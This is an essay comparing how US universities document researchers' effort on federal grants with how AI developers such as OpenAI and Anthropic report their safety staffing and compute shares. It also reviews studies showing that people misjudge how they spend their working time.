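# University Effort Reporting and the Measurement of AI Researchers' Time on Safety

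## Claims about safety staffing, and why universities offer a comparison

Effort reporting is how US universities document the way their researchers divide paid time among federal grants, teaching and other duties. A federal agency that pays a quarter of a professor's salary wants evidence that about a quarter of the professor's work went to its project. Universities and the government have argued since the 1960s about what that evidence should be.

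Companies that build large AI models have far less developed systems than universities for tracking how researchers divide their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish figures or promises about the share of their people or resources that goes to safety, and readers may reasonably ask what records support the figures. No law requires AI developers to record researchers' hours, and no developer appears to have published such a record.

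"Safety" in these figures includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and evaluation, which tests models for dangerous abilities or misbehavior, for example by checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually distinguish both from product work, which makes models more capable, useful or saleable. Some tasks, such as training a model to follow instructions, serve both safety and product aims, so a company can substantially change its safety share by how it classifies them.

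### The published figures

Four numbers come up often in arguments about how much developers do for safety.

| Who and when | Figure | Share of what | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20 percent | Computing power it had secured by then | Pledge |
| Bengio and others, May 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Demand |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Roughly 5 to 10 percent | Employees | Forecast of what a security standard would need |
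| Anthropic, September 2026 | About 6 percent | Computing power used for research in one week | Estimate |

OpenAI made its pledge when it set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company pledged 20 percent of the computing power, or compute, that it had secured to date, over four years. The base was therefore fixed in mid-2023, while the company kept buying chips. If its compute grew tenfold in that time, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 2 percent of the final total. The announcement set no yearly amounts, so a slow start did not clearly break the promise.

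In May 2024, before the pledge could be tested, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into the four-year period. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had published no account of its compute by purpose, so outsiders had to rely on departing staff and anonymous sources to judge whether it had kept the pledge.

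In a *Science* article, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, a broader category than alignment and evaluation. To show how far behind safety was, the article used a measure based on papers rather than money, an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety.

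Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 percent is the only one of the four based on headcount. It comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections Anthropic will require as its models grow more dangerous. These employees do security and closely related work, such as protecting the files that make up a trained model from theft. Most of this is neither alignment nor evaluation work, and the range is an expectation about how many people the standard would require. Citing it as the proportion of Anthropic's staff who work on safety would therefore be a mistake.

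The 6 percent figure differs in that it describes something that had already happened. Anthropic released it on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Gan says the estimate is based on best-effort labels for a single week. That week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. One week is a small sample for work that comes in bursts, since a large training run or a round of testing before a release could shift the split considerably.

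Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research compute, which is only part of its total compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement, the filing it made before selling shares to the public, that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That 73 percent includes research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of it were research, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4.4 percent of the total.

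### Compute, money, headcount and hours

None of these four figures measures hours, and none can be converted into hours without further information. According to IT之家, Anthropic itself cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share does not directly represent the company's overall effort on safety.

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety, and each of those 20 uses a quarter as much compute as each of the other 80. Safety then takes 5.9 percent of research compute and 20 percent of the researchers. At a second company with 100 researchers who all use the same amount of compute, 6 percent of compute would mean 6 safety researchers. Anthropic's estimate is compatible with either company.

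Headcount is a closer measure of hours, but it can still be far off. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 20 of them on the safety team. The safety team spends half its time on safety and half helping to ship products, while the other 80 employees each spend 5 percent of their time on safety tests. If everyone works the same hours, safety gets 14 percent of them, but an organization chart would show 20 percent. Headcount could instead understate safety work at a company with a tiny safety team and a lot of testing spread among its engineers.

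Money brings a further difficulty, because AI developers spend so much of it on chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, broke down 2025 spending at three companies:

- MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters.
- Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half.
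- Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research compute over the year. Its staff costs sit inside a $2.9 billion remainder that Epoch AI could not separate from other expenses.

The breakdown has no line for safety at any of the three companies, but it does allow a rough check on the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. Staff account for about 25 percent of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. Even if every employee at either company worked only on safety, salaries alone would fall short of a third. A developer would have to shift compute as well as staff to safety to meet that target, and a record of hours could not show whether it had done so.

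Some outsiders have tried to estimate researchers' time on safety from what developers publish. *safety blogs*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *how much of ai labs research is safety*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used an AI model to classify each as safety work or not by its title. The analysis warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, since adding a paper to an index differs from putting a post on a company's front page. It treats DeepMind's share as the better reflection of researchers' time. That may be right, but a title doesn't show whether a paper took two people a month or twenty people a year, and the count omits unpublished work.

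Developers report compute even though it is a poor guide to effort. Anthropic's stated reason is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Software can log every job that runs on a chip, but a researcher who spends a week reading model outputs and thinking about what went wrong leaves much less of a record.

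Anthropic has come somewhat closer to describing what its staff do. IT之家 reports that, to measure automation, the company extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. This shows that a developer can learn a good deal about its work from records it already has. But the published results count tasks by how much of the work AI did, and don't report how staff divided their hours between safety and product.

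### What outsiders can check

Even the compute figures are based on imprecise records. According to its registration statement, Anthropic plans and assesses a single pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload," and Gan concludes that AI labs "do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need." Anthropic does plan to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access to internal data, and it lists monitoring metrics such as these among their tasks.

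Outside reviews so far have relied mostly on companies' own descriptions of themselves. For one safety index, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) asked Anthropic 34 mostly multiple-choice questions, with instructions to pick the options closest to its current practice. A panel of independent experts then took the answers into account. Such a questionnaire can reveal practices that a company has never published, but the answers are still self-reported.

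*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The scores apply only to the documents, so a company may have auditors its policy doesn't mention, but they are little help to an outside reader trying to check its safety share.

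*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something stricter. Each developer would log all its computing jobs and publish the split between safety and capabilities at intervals such as every two weeks, and a third party would verify it. Any work that advances capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, which would probably give a lower safety share than a company's own labels. The plan tracks the use of chips, not staff time. A companion piece, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), treats activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense if the aim is to slow AI progress by limiting compute, but it leaves out much of what researchers spend their days on. People who want an account of staff time have to look outside the AI industry for a working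 model.

### How universities account for effort

US universities have run such a system for decades. Federal agencies such as the National Institutes of Health pay for research through grants, which normally go to the university, and the university charges part of its researchers' salaries to the grants. The principal investigator is the researcher who leads a grant-funded project and is responsible for its spending. Effort is the percentage of a person's total paid work spent on one activity. A professor who works 60 hours a week and spends 15 of them on a grant has 25 percent effort on it, as does a colleague who spends 10 hours out of 40. Traditionally, the researcher or someone else who knows the work periodically signs an effort report, a statement confirming after the fact how the person's effort was divided. The federal rule now allows other kinds of records too.

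Several parties may check an effort report. University administrators compare its percentages with what payroll charged to each grant. An outside accounting firm audits the federal spending of any university that receives substantial federal funds. A federal agency's inspector general, its independent audit and investigation office, can also sample salary charges and ask for the evidence. When the evidence is missing or contradicts the charge, the agency can demand its money back, and a knowingly false figure can lead to a lawsuit.

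The main difference from AI developers is that a university uses its effort figure to claim public money. If a professor earns $160,000 and the university charges 25 percent of that to a grant, the government pays $40,000. If the professor's real effort was 15 percent, the university has collected $16,000 too much and owes the government a refund. A developer's safety figure is usually voluntary. Nobody pays Anthropic or OpenAI based on the share they report, so an inflated share creates no overcharge for an auditor to find. Stelling and colleagues note that California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, but this applies to a safety share only if the company has written one into the framework.

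The comparison is useful despite this gap, because in both cases the organization that compiles the number benefits when it is high. A university that overstates effort on a grant collects more money, and a developer that overstates its work on safety may look better to regulators, recruits and the public. Universities have had to defend their numbers to auditors who could take the money back, and the resulting audit reports and legal settlements are public.

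## How a US university documents a researcher's effort

When a US university appoints a professor, it sets an institutional base salary, which is the yearly pay for all the duties of the appointment, including research, teaching and administration. This salary excludes outside income, such as pay for consulting for a company. The university can charge a federal grant for at most a proportionate share of the base salary, unless the funding agency has agreed otherwise beforehand. This limit keeps the rate of pay for grant work the same as the rate for teaching.

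Suppose the professor's base salary is $180,000, or $90,000 over six months, and the grant proposal promised 30 percent effort. Researchers often promise more effort than they could deliver if every proposal succeeded. Agencies reject many proposals, so universities accept pending promises that add up to more than 100 percent, and they have procedures for lowering the percentages if too many grants are funded. *Compensation, Effort Commitments, and Certification* (2007), a guide from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research institutions, warns that auditors may still disapprove of totals above 100 percent.

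Once the grant starts, an administrator enters the plan in the payroll system. Each month the system charges $4,500 of the professor's $15,000 pay to the grant, for a total of $27,000 after six months. At this stage the charge is only a forecast based on the plan, so it would be the same if the professor had spent all six months teaching.

The professor, or someone else in a position to know, then reviews the period and concludes that 20 percent of the professor's effort went to the grant.

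| Activity | Planned effort | Charge during the work | Actual effort | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | 30% | $27,000 | 20% | $18,000 |
| All other university work | 70% | $63,000 | 80% | $72,000 |
| Total | 100% | $90,000 | 100% | $90,000 |

The university must now move $9,000 off the grant, for instance onto its own funds. It can't move the charge to another grant just because that grant has money left, because the rules forbid borrowing from one project to support another. Accountants call the correction a cost transfer, and COGR concedes that people sometimes treat a large number of transfers as a sign of poor controls. That discourages checking, since a university that checks its plans honestly will make more corrections than one that never does. COGR proposed calling the transfers "confirmations of effort distribution" instead, though a new name would do little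 to change this incentive.

Some universities don't correct a charge when it is within 5 percent of the reported effort. In 2007 COGR was still asking federal officials to formally recognize this practice. If the 5 percent means five percentage points, up to $4,500 of the professor's pay could stay on the wrong account.

The last step is confirmation. Traditionally, a central office prepares the effort report, the department's business administrator reviews it, and the professor signs a statement that the percentages reasonably reflect the work. The central office keeps the signed original in case an auditor asks for it. Under the rules in force in 2007, professors at universities that used after-the-fact reports confirmed their effort every academic term, and at least every six months. Universities could instead confirm a plan once a year, provided they recorded significant changes.

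If the professor had worked 40 percent on the grant, the university could have ignored the extra 10 percentage points. In January 2001 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told universities that they no longer had to document faculty effort on a project beyond what the faculty had promised. Effort records are therefore better for catching a shortfall, which costs the government money, than for measuring how much work a project received.

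### What the current federal rule requires

The governing rule is section 200.430 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its paragraph (g) covers records of pay. In the version current in August 2026, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Compensation—personal services*, the paragraph begins with the general standard that salary charges "must be based on records that accurately reflect the work performed." Nine numbered clauses then set out what such records need, and several of them make the standard much less strict than "accurately" suggests.

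Clause (i) requires a system of internal control, meaning the routines an organization uses to catch its own mistakes. One example is a payroll system that blocks charges to a grant after its end date. The controls must provide "reasonable assurance", but not a guarantee, that charges are accurate, allowable and properly allocated. Clauses (ii) and (v) require the records to be part of the university's official files and to follow its established accounting policies, so a professor's private spreadsheet is not enough by itself.

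Under clause (vi), the records must support how the university divides the salary of anyone who works on more than one activity, such as two grants, or a grant and teaching. This requirement doesn't apply to a technician who spends the whole year on one grant.

Budget estimates come next, in clause (vii). A university may not rest its final charge on an estimate made before the work, but it may use the estimate in the meantime, as in the professor's first six payrolls. It has to meet three conditions:

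- The method of estimating must produce reasonable approximations of the work.
- The university must promptly record significant changes in what people do.
- It must review the interim charges periodically after the work and make every adjustment needed for the final amount to be accurate.

The rule doesn't define "periodically." It also lets universities disregard swings in effort that last one or two months, as long as the split is reasonable over a longer period. If the professor spent 10 percent of effort on the grant during two months of heavy teaching and 40 percent during the other four, the average would be 30 percent and the university could leave the $27,000 unchanged, even though a monthly record would show effort above or below the plan in every month.

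Some disputes about timing remain despite that flexibility. According to COGR, the National Science Foundation has traditionally paid many professors for two summer months, on top of a nine-month academic salary. These professors often do much of the research during the academic year, yet the foundation seemed to expect them to work on nothing else during the months it paid for. A professor who finished all the promised work by May and spent July on another project could have given the grant its full effort and still have charged it for the wrong months.

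Clause (viii) allows percentages in place of hours, because what counts as a full workload varies. Clause (ix), the best known, recognizes that teaching, research, service and administration are "often inextricably intermingled" in universities and does not require a precise assessment of each. A professor who spends an hour going through a grant's data with a doctoral student is doing research and teaching at once. Any division of that hour between the two would be arbitrary, even on a more exact form.

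If a university's records meet all these standards, paragraph (g)(2) doesn't require further support for the charge, except for staff whom federal law entitles to overtime pay. For them, the university must also record the total hours worked each day. One laboratory can therefore charge the same grant for a technician whose hours are recorded daily and a professor whose effort is recorded as a percentage for the half-year. The technician's daily total doesn't show how the hours were split between projects, so the university still needs a record of that.

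Other parts of the paragraph allow state, local and tribal governments, with approval, to use methods such as random moment sampling, which estimates how staff split their time from what they are doing at randomly chosen moments. The rule also encourages the agencies that oversee overhead costs to approve plans based on outcomes and milestones. Under such a plan, a university would support its charges with evidence of what a project achieved, and might have little need to document hours.

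### Why the total matters

The remaining two clauses, (iii) and (iv), require a university's records to reasonably reflect all the activity it pays a person for, up to 100 percent, and to cover federally funded work and all other paid work together. A professor with three grants therefore can't have 40 percent effort on each. If each grant had a separate record, all three figures might look plausible, and nobody would notice that they added up to 120 percent.

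The total hours worked also determine how much salary a given number of hours represents. If the professor spends 12 hours a week on the grant, that is 30 percent of a 40-hour week, and the $27,000 charge is right. In a 60-hour week it is 20 percent, and the charge has to fall by $9,000. The grant work is the same in both cases, but the salary doesn't rise with the total hours, so $90,000 over 26 weeks works out at about $87 an hour for a 40-hour week and $58 for a 60-hour week.

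So a professor can report the grant hours accurately and still get the percentage wrong by forgetting 20 hours a week of grading, committee meetings and evening email. An auditor who checked only the 12 grant hours would miss the error. The same mistake could distort an AI researcher's reported share of time on safety. A researcher at an AI developer who left out the late nights before a product launch would report too high a percentage for safety.

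The hardest part of calculating effort is deciding what belongs in the total. Outside consulting is excluded because the university doesn't pay for it. But if a university has no adequate written policy on outside work, the government may require it to divide its staff's effort between university duties and outside jobs. It is less clear whether reading a journal article on a Sunday counts. COGR complained that strict interpretations of a full workload left professors little freedom to volunteer their time and made them feel that the university "owns" them around the clock, including weekends. Each university has to write its own definition of total effort, so 20 percent at one may not be quite the same amount of work as 20 percent at another, even for people who work identical hours.

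### Signed effort reports are optional

University staff sometimes treat the signed effort report as a federal requirement. Tulane University's *Effort Reporting*, an undated web page, describes the reports as "required by Federal research sponsors." This was a fair summary of the old rules, though they left universities some choice of method. It has been wrong as a general statement since 26 December 2014, when the Uniform Guidance, the set of federal grant rules that includes section 200.430, took effect. Universities can still require their staff to sign, and many do.

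Universities had lobbied for the change. In *A-21 Task Force Document on Effort Reporting Requirement*, Kennedy (2011) asked a government task force on COGR's behalf to discontinue the requirement. COGR's *Guide to Office of Management and Budget Uniform Guidance, Section 200.430 Compensation* (2015) told members that effort reports were "still allowable" but no longer required. It quotes OMB's explanation that a university or its auditor might otherwise focus on prescribed reports and certifications that "alone may be ineffective in assuring full accountability." OMB wanted them to look at the whole system of controls. Some universities have since moved to payroll certification, in which the principal investigator confirms the salaries charged to a project.

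A university that drops the form still has to do the review. Signed reports used to be the ordinary way of keeping records. They are now a remedy under paragraph (g)(8), which lets the government demand personnel activity reports, including certifications in wording it prescribes, if a university's records fall short of the standards.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a broad rewrite of the grant rules in May 2026. The section-by-section explanation of the cost rules in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) lists no change to section 200.430. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a funding law President Trump signed on 2 September bars OMB from finishing the rewrite before 11 December 2026. In mid-November, Congress had not yet decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to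 decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

### Why the rule accepts estimates

The government began accepting estimates during a long dispute with professors. In 1958 the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, issued Circular A-21, which set out the costs universities could charge to federal research. The National Institutes of Health began requiring effort reports in 1963. In 1964 universities feared that the bureau would recommend something close to time cards for professors, so they offered effort reports as a compromise. By the spring of 1966 the requirement applied to every researcher with a federal grant.

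*Effort Reports*, a 1966 editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, describes the early years of effort reporting and calls the requirement meaningless. Harvard's form had a "committed effort" column, already filled in with the percentage of salary that the grant or the university's own contribution covered. Next to it was a column for "actual effort," and researchers knew that a lower number there could oblige Harvard to pay back part of the grant after an audit. The editorial also made the sweeping claim that no one at Harvard pretended the forms were to be filled out honestly, but gave no figures to support it. Its criticism of the form is stronger, because anyone who is given the expected answer in print and a financial reason to repeat it will probably copy it.

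In 1967 the bureau amended Circular A-21 to require universities to document faculty effort in detail, and professors objected fiercely. Some people in universities thought the critics went too far. *Research* (1967), a letter in *Science*, agreed with an earlier correspondent about several of the problems but argued that he had misunderstood why the government wanted the reports and what they might lead to.

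The bureau sent out a committee led by one of its officials, Cecil Goode, with members from the National Science Foundation and the General Accounting Office. Jamison interviewed Richard Leahy, who led the opposition at Harvard, for *Fight to Remove Effort Reporting Shows Progress*, a February 1968 Crimson article. Leahy called the method of accounting petty. He also thought it arbitrary that scientists with government grants had to file reports while those with government contracts did not. But he accepted that anyone who takes federal money "must account for that money some way," so the remaining dispute was over the method.

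The committee's inquiry covered 22 universities and more than 350 people, and the bureau softened the circular in response to the committee's 1968 report. Through the 1970s, universities could use a "stipulated salary," a fixed level of support for each person that they agreed on with federal officials. They could also charge salaries through the payroll system and confirm them by methods similar to those used later. A stipulated salary would be hard to defend under today's rule, because budget estimates alone can't support a charge.

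By the mid-1970s, federal officials doubted that universities were following even the looser rules, and in 1979 OMB tightened them. Universities now had to either monitor each person's planned workload and document any changes, or collect "personnel activity reports" after the work was done. They also had to account for 100 percent of the activity they paid for, and whoever confirmed the figures needed first-hand knowledge of the work.

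Faculty objected again, and early in 1982 Yale turned down a federal grant because the project's senior researcher refused to sign an effort report. Yale was the first university to reject a grant over the rule, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Supports Grant Rule Changes*. A task force led by OMB official Glenn Schleede and University of Michigan president Harold Shapiro had been working on a compromise, and OMB adopted most of it later that year.

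The 1982 version kept many of the ideas from 1979 but made them easier to live with:

- A person with "suitable means of verification" could confirm the effort, even without first-hand knowledge.
- Professors could put work outside their grants in a single residual category, much like "all other university work" in the table above.
- OMB dropped the explicit reference to 100 percent, though universities still had to account for the activity they paid for.
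- Universities whose methods met the criteria did not have to supply additional documentation.

The residual category saved professors a lot of form-filling without changing the total. OMB went further in 1986 by letting universities recover the cost of faculty administration at a flat 3.6 percent, so professors no longer had to report that time. The chronology from 1967 to 1982 is in a history that the National Research Council's *Report of the Workshop on the Effort Reporting Requirements of OMB Circular* (1984) reprinted and COGR summarized in its 2007 guide.

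Circular A-21 also contained an earlier version of today's clause (ix), on intermingled duties. Under that version, a precise assessment was not always feasible or expected, and the government relied on estimates "in which a degree of tolerance is appropriate." The current clause still excuses universities from precision, but it omits the sentence about tolerance, and the 100 percent limit is back in the text. A university that defends a rough percentage today has to rely on words such as "reasonably" elsewhere in the paragraph.

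Intermingled duties are a good reason to forgive imprecision in how professors classify their work, but not imprecision that arises because a professor has forgotten by June how much of February they spent on the grant.

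## Why percentages estimated afterwards are unreliable

A professor who signs an effort report in June for work done since January is estimating percentages weeks or months after the work. The professor may have forgotten some of the work or misjudged the length of the working week. Rounding adds further error, and the estimate can also be influenced by the planned percentage printed on the form or by a sense of which answer the university would like.

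Few researchers have tested effort reports directly. The dissertation *A characterization and analysis of faculty activity and productivity reporting systems* collected the views of a sample of professors at the US universities that spent the most on science and engineering research. The professors saw little accuracy or validity in time-based reports, but their opinions don't measure the error. Better evidence comes from studies of other kinds of work that compare people's estimates with diaries, observers' notes or computer logs.

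### Forgetting

Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, studied 33 students in an introductory programming course at Utah State University. The students installed software that logged their keystrokes while they did their assignments, wherever and whenever they liked, and most spread an assignment over several days. Afterwards they reported how many hours it had taken. Across 105 submissions, the median student reported 1.45 hours for every hour logged. At the start of the course, 79 percent had agreed that they could remember how long they worked on an assignment, but these students were no more accurate than the others.

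Keystrokes are an imperfect measure of work, since a student may stop typing to think. Hart and colleagues used a statistical model that counts a pause of up to 45 seconds as work, ignores any pause over two hours and assigns each pause in between a probability of being work. They also calculated the shortest and longest times consistent with each log, by counting none or all of the in-between pauses. About half of the students' estimates fell outside even that range.

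This kind of error affects percentages less than hours. A researcher who overestimates every activity by 45 percent still gets the shares right. The shares go wrong when people overestimate some activities more than others, and some evidence suggests they do. Students with lower marks tended to overestimate more, which Hart and colleagues connect to earlier findings that mentally demanding work seems longer in retrospect. An AI researcher who spent two frustrating days on a safety evaluation and three easy ones on product code might therefore remember an even split.

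### Misjudging the working week

In a time diary, people go through a day's activities in order, so the total has to come to 24 hours. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared such diaries from a large US government survey with the same people's estimates of their weekly hours. Workers estimated about 39 hours on average, while their diaries implied about 36. The paper puts the usual overestimate at 5 to 10 percent. It also reports that 1,796 Belgian workers who kept diaries for a full week tended to overestimate their hours.

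Frazis and Stewart (2014), two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the American survey, disputed the American result in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* They calculated the proportion of men in the sample from the main table's averages for men, for women and for everyone. In one column it came out at minus 14 percent, so the table contained mistakes. When they redid the analysis, people overestimated their "usual" week by 2.0 to 3.7 hours, depending on the survey, but overestimated the hours they had actually worked in the previous week by only 0.2. Interviewers had first asked about time off and overtime in that week, which may have helped. A question about one recent week therefore seems much safer than one about a typical week, and a half-yearly effort report is closer to the second.

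People can also underestimate their hours. In *Teachers’ working time as a risk factor for their mental health*, German secondary school teachers estimated that they worked 42.8 hours a week, then logged an average of 45.2 hours a week over the next four weeks.

Errors of this size in the total change a percentage only a little. For example, 12 hours is 22 percent of a 54-hour week and 20 percent of a 60-hour one. People can make much larger errors in dividing up the total. *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative* (Becker, Kempf and colleagues, 2010) found such errors at a university hospital in Freiburg, Germany. A medical student shadowed 32 doctors through a whole working day and timed what they did. Thirty-one of the doctors then estimated how long they spent on various tasks each day.

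| Activity | Observed | Doctors' estimate | Observed share of day | Estimated share of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with patients | 79 min | 133 min | 12% | 21% |
| Talking with relatives | 6 min | 43 min | 1% | 7% |
| Documentation | 148 min | 226 min | 22% | 35% |
| Whole working day | 659 min | 644 min | 100% | 100% |

The doctors estimated the length of the day almost exactly right, but their estimates for the three activities add up to 62 percent of it, and the observer recorded 35 percent. Their estimates leave 242 minutes for everything else, compared with the 426 the observer counted. Some doctors may have counted the same minutes twice, for instance when they took notes during a conversation, while the observer generally put each minute in one category.

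Some people's estimates add up to more time than they had. Robinson and colleagues report that when surveys ask people about nearly all their activities, the totals tend to be considerably more than the 168 hours in a week. Technical workers make the same mistake about their jobs. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers about their use of AI, including how they divided their working time. It flagged a response if even the lowest reading of its time figures came to 150 percent or more. These impossible totals were by far the most common sign of bad data in the survey. Requiring the figures to add up to 100 percent removes the contradiction but doesn't reveal which figure was too high.

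### Rounding

Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, had 13 programmers on a very large software project fill in a time diary every day for a year. The diary took two to three minutes a day, and the programmers generally rounded to the nearest half hour. In a separate experiment, the researchers checked diaries by watching people work. On one day that they describe as typical, the programmer's diary had a single entry, for design work, while the observer's notes had 13 entries and showed only about five hours of design in a nine-to-ten-hour day. Perry and colleagues still judged the diaries good enough for coarse data. These diaries were contemporaneous records, meaning they were made during the work or within a day or so. A professor who certifies effort for half a year has to summarize far more work in one number.

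Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points changes each figure by at most 2.5 points, and in a large group the upward and downward changes often cancel. They don't cancel when many people spend a similar, small share of their time on the same thing. Suppose 300 of a company's 400 researchers each spend 2 percent of their time on safety tests, which is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. All 300 round down to zero, so the company's figures omit the equivalent of 6 full-time safety researchers. If they each spent 3 percent, they would all round up to 5, and the company would report 15 full-time equivalents when it had 9.

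### The planned percentage and METR's trial

People's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Harvard's prefilled form from the 1960s encouraged this. No published experiment appears to have measured how strongly a preprinted effort percentage affects the answer, but even a moderate effect could defeat the purpose of the form. The professor in the earlier example planned 30 percent effort on a grant and delivered 20. If the professor's estimate falls halfway between the printed figure and the actual one, the professor reports 25 percent, and the university moves $4,500 off the grant instead of the correct $9,000. A university that ignores differences of up to five percentage points would move nothing.

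*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest evidence, a randomized trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed.

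The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

Anchoring could explain why the second estimate stayed so close to the forecast. But the programmers may also have kept believing that AI helps, and some said that work with AI felt like less effort. The trial had no group that skipped the forecasts, so it can't separate these explanations. Hart and colleagues suggest an experiment that could do so by telling one group of students to expect a programming assignment to take a certain time, telling a second group a different time, and telling a third nothing. A university could adapt this by printing 10 percent on some effort forms and 30 percent on others, and leaving the rest blank.

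METR's trial also gives some support for recording time promptly. The 19 percent figure is based on times the programmers reported themselves, task by task. For the tasks with usable screen recordings, these reports implied a slowdown of 24 percent, and the length of the recordings implied 25 percent. So the programmers misjudged the overall effect of AI, but their reports on individual tasks were accurate enough to reveal it. The check would not detect a programmer who overstated every task by the same proportion, because the comparison between AI and no AI would stay the same.

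The trial is evidence that experienced people can be confident and wrong about their own time, even for work they have just done. But the gap of 39 percentage points between belief and measurement doesn't apply to effort reports. The programmers had to judge how long a task would have taken under conditions that never happened, which is harder than remembering how they spent a week.

The trial also did not test today's AI tools. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and it published results the following February (METR 2026). Among the 10 programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent (confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more). Among the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4 percent (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks these figures probably understate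 the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Some participants also had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while an AI agent finished the task.

### The answer an employer wants

People tend to overstate activities that others approve of, a tendency that survey researchers call social desirability bias. Robinson and colleagues collected several examples from the United States:

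- People estimated that they spent 1.5 hours a week at religious services, but their diaries showed about 1 hour.
- They estimated 2 hours of volunteering a week, twice what the diaries showed.
- They claimed less than 20 hours of free time a week, while the diaries showed at least 35.

Part of this has innocent explanations, such as counting the drive to church. Forgetting can't explain all of it, at least for housework. Men estimated 23 hours of housework a week and recorded 10, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17. The gap was no smaller when researchers asked only about the previous day, which people should remember fairly well.

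People also misreport the time they spend on paid work. *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time* compared self-reported timesheets from stockroom managers in Senegal with continuous observation. The managers overstated their time on productive tasks and understated their time waiting.

People can lean toward the welcome answer without intending to deceive, so this bias differs from deliberate inflation. At an AI company that advertises its commitment to safety, a researcher may recall the safety part of a mixed week more readily than the rest. If a researcher's manager cares mostly about a product launch, the researcher may instead recall the product work more readily.

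Warning people about the bias might reduce it. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work than any other group in its 2026 survey. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowledge of earlier findings that people had overestimated AI's benefits. But it also says staff may have given those findings too much weight, in which case they too may have shifted their estimates toward an answer they associated with their employer.

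### Shared bias and individual error

A simple equation separates the errors that a large survey removes from those that it leaves in place:

reported share = true share + shared bias + individual error

The shared bias is the average error across everyone who answers. An individual error is the difference between one person's error and that average. These differences are positive for some people and negative for others, and they average about zero across a large group. Frazis and Stewart similarly model reported working hours as the true hours plus an error, and they point out that the average error need not be zero.

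Suppose an AI company asks all 400 of its researchers what share of their time went to safety, and the true average is 20 percent. Individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so if they follow a bell curve, about a third of the researchers are off by more than 15 points, before counting any bias they share. The average is still precise, because its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is 15 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.75 points.

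If the estimates also share an upward bias of 6 points, perhaps because everyone knows that the company wants a high figure, the average would center on 26 percent instead of the true 20. If the company repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the averages would fall between 24.5 and 27.5 percent. Publishing the result with a margin of error of 1.5 points would make the company look careful, but the published range would almost always exclude the true figure.

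Surveying more people would hardly help. The last column of this table combines chance error and bias by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Respondents | Standard error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.00 points | 6 points | 6.71 points |
| 100 | 1.50 points | 6 points | 6.18 points |
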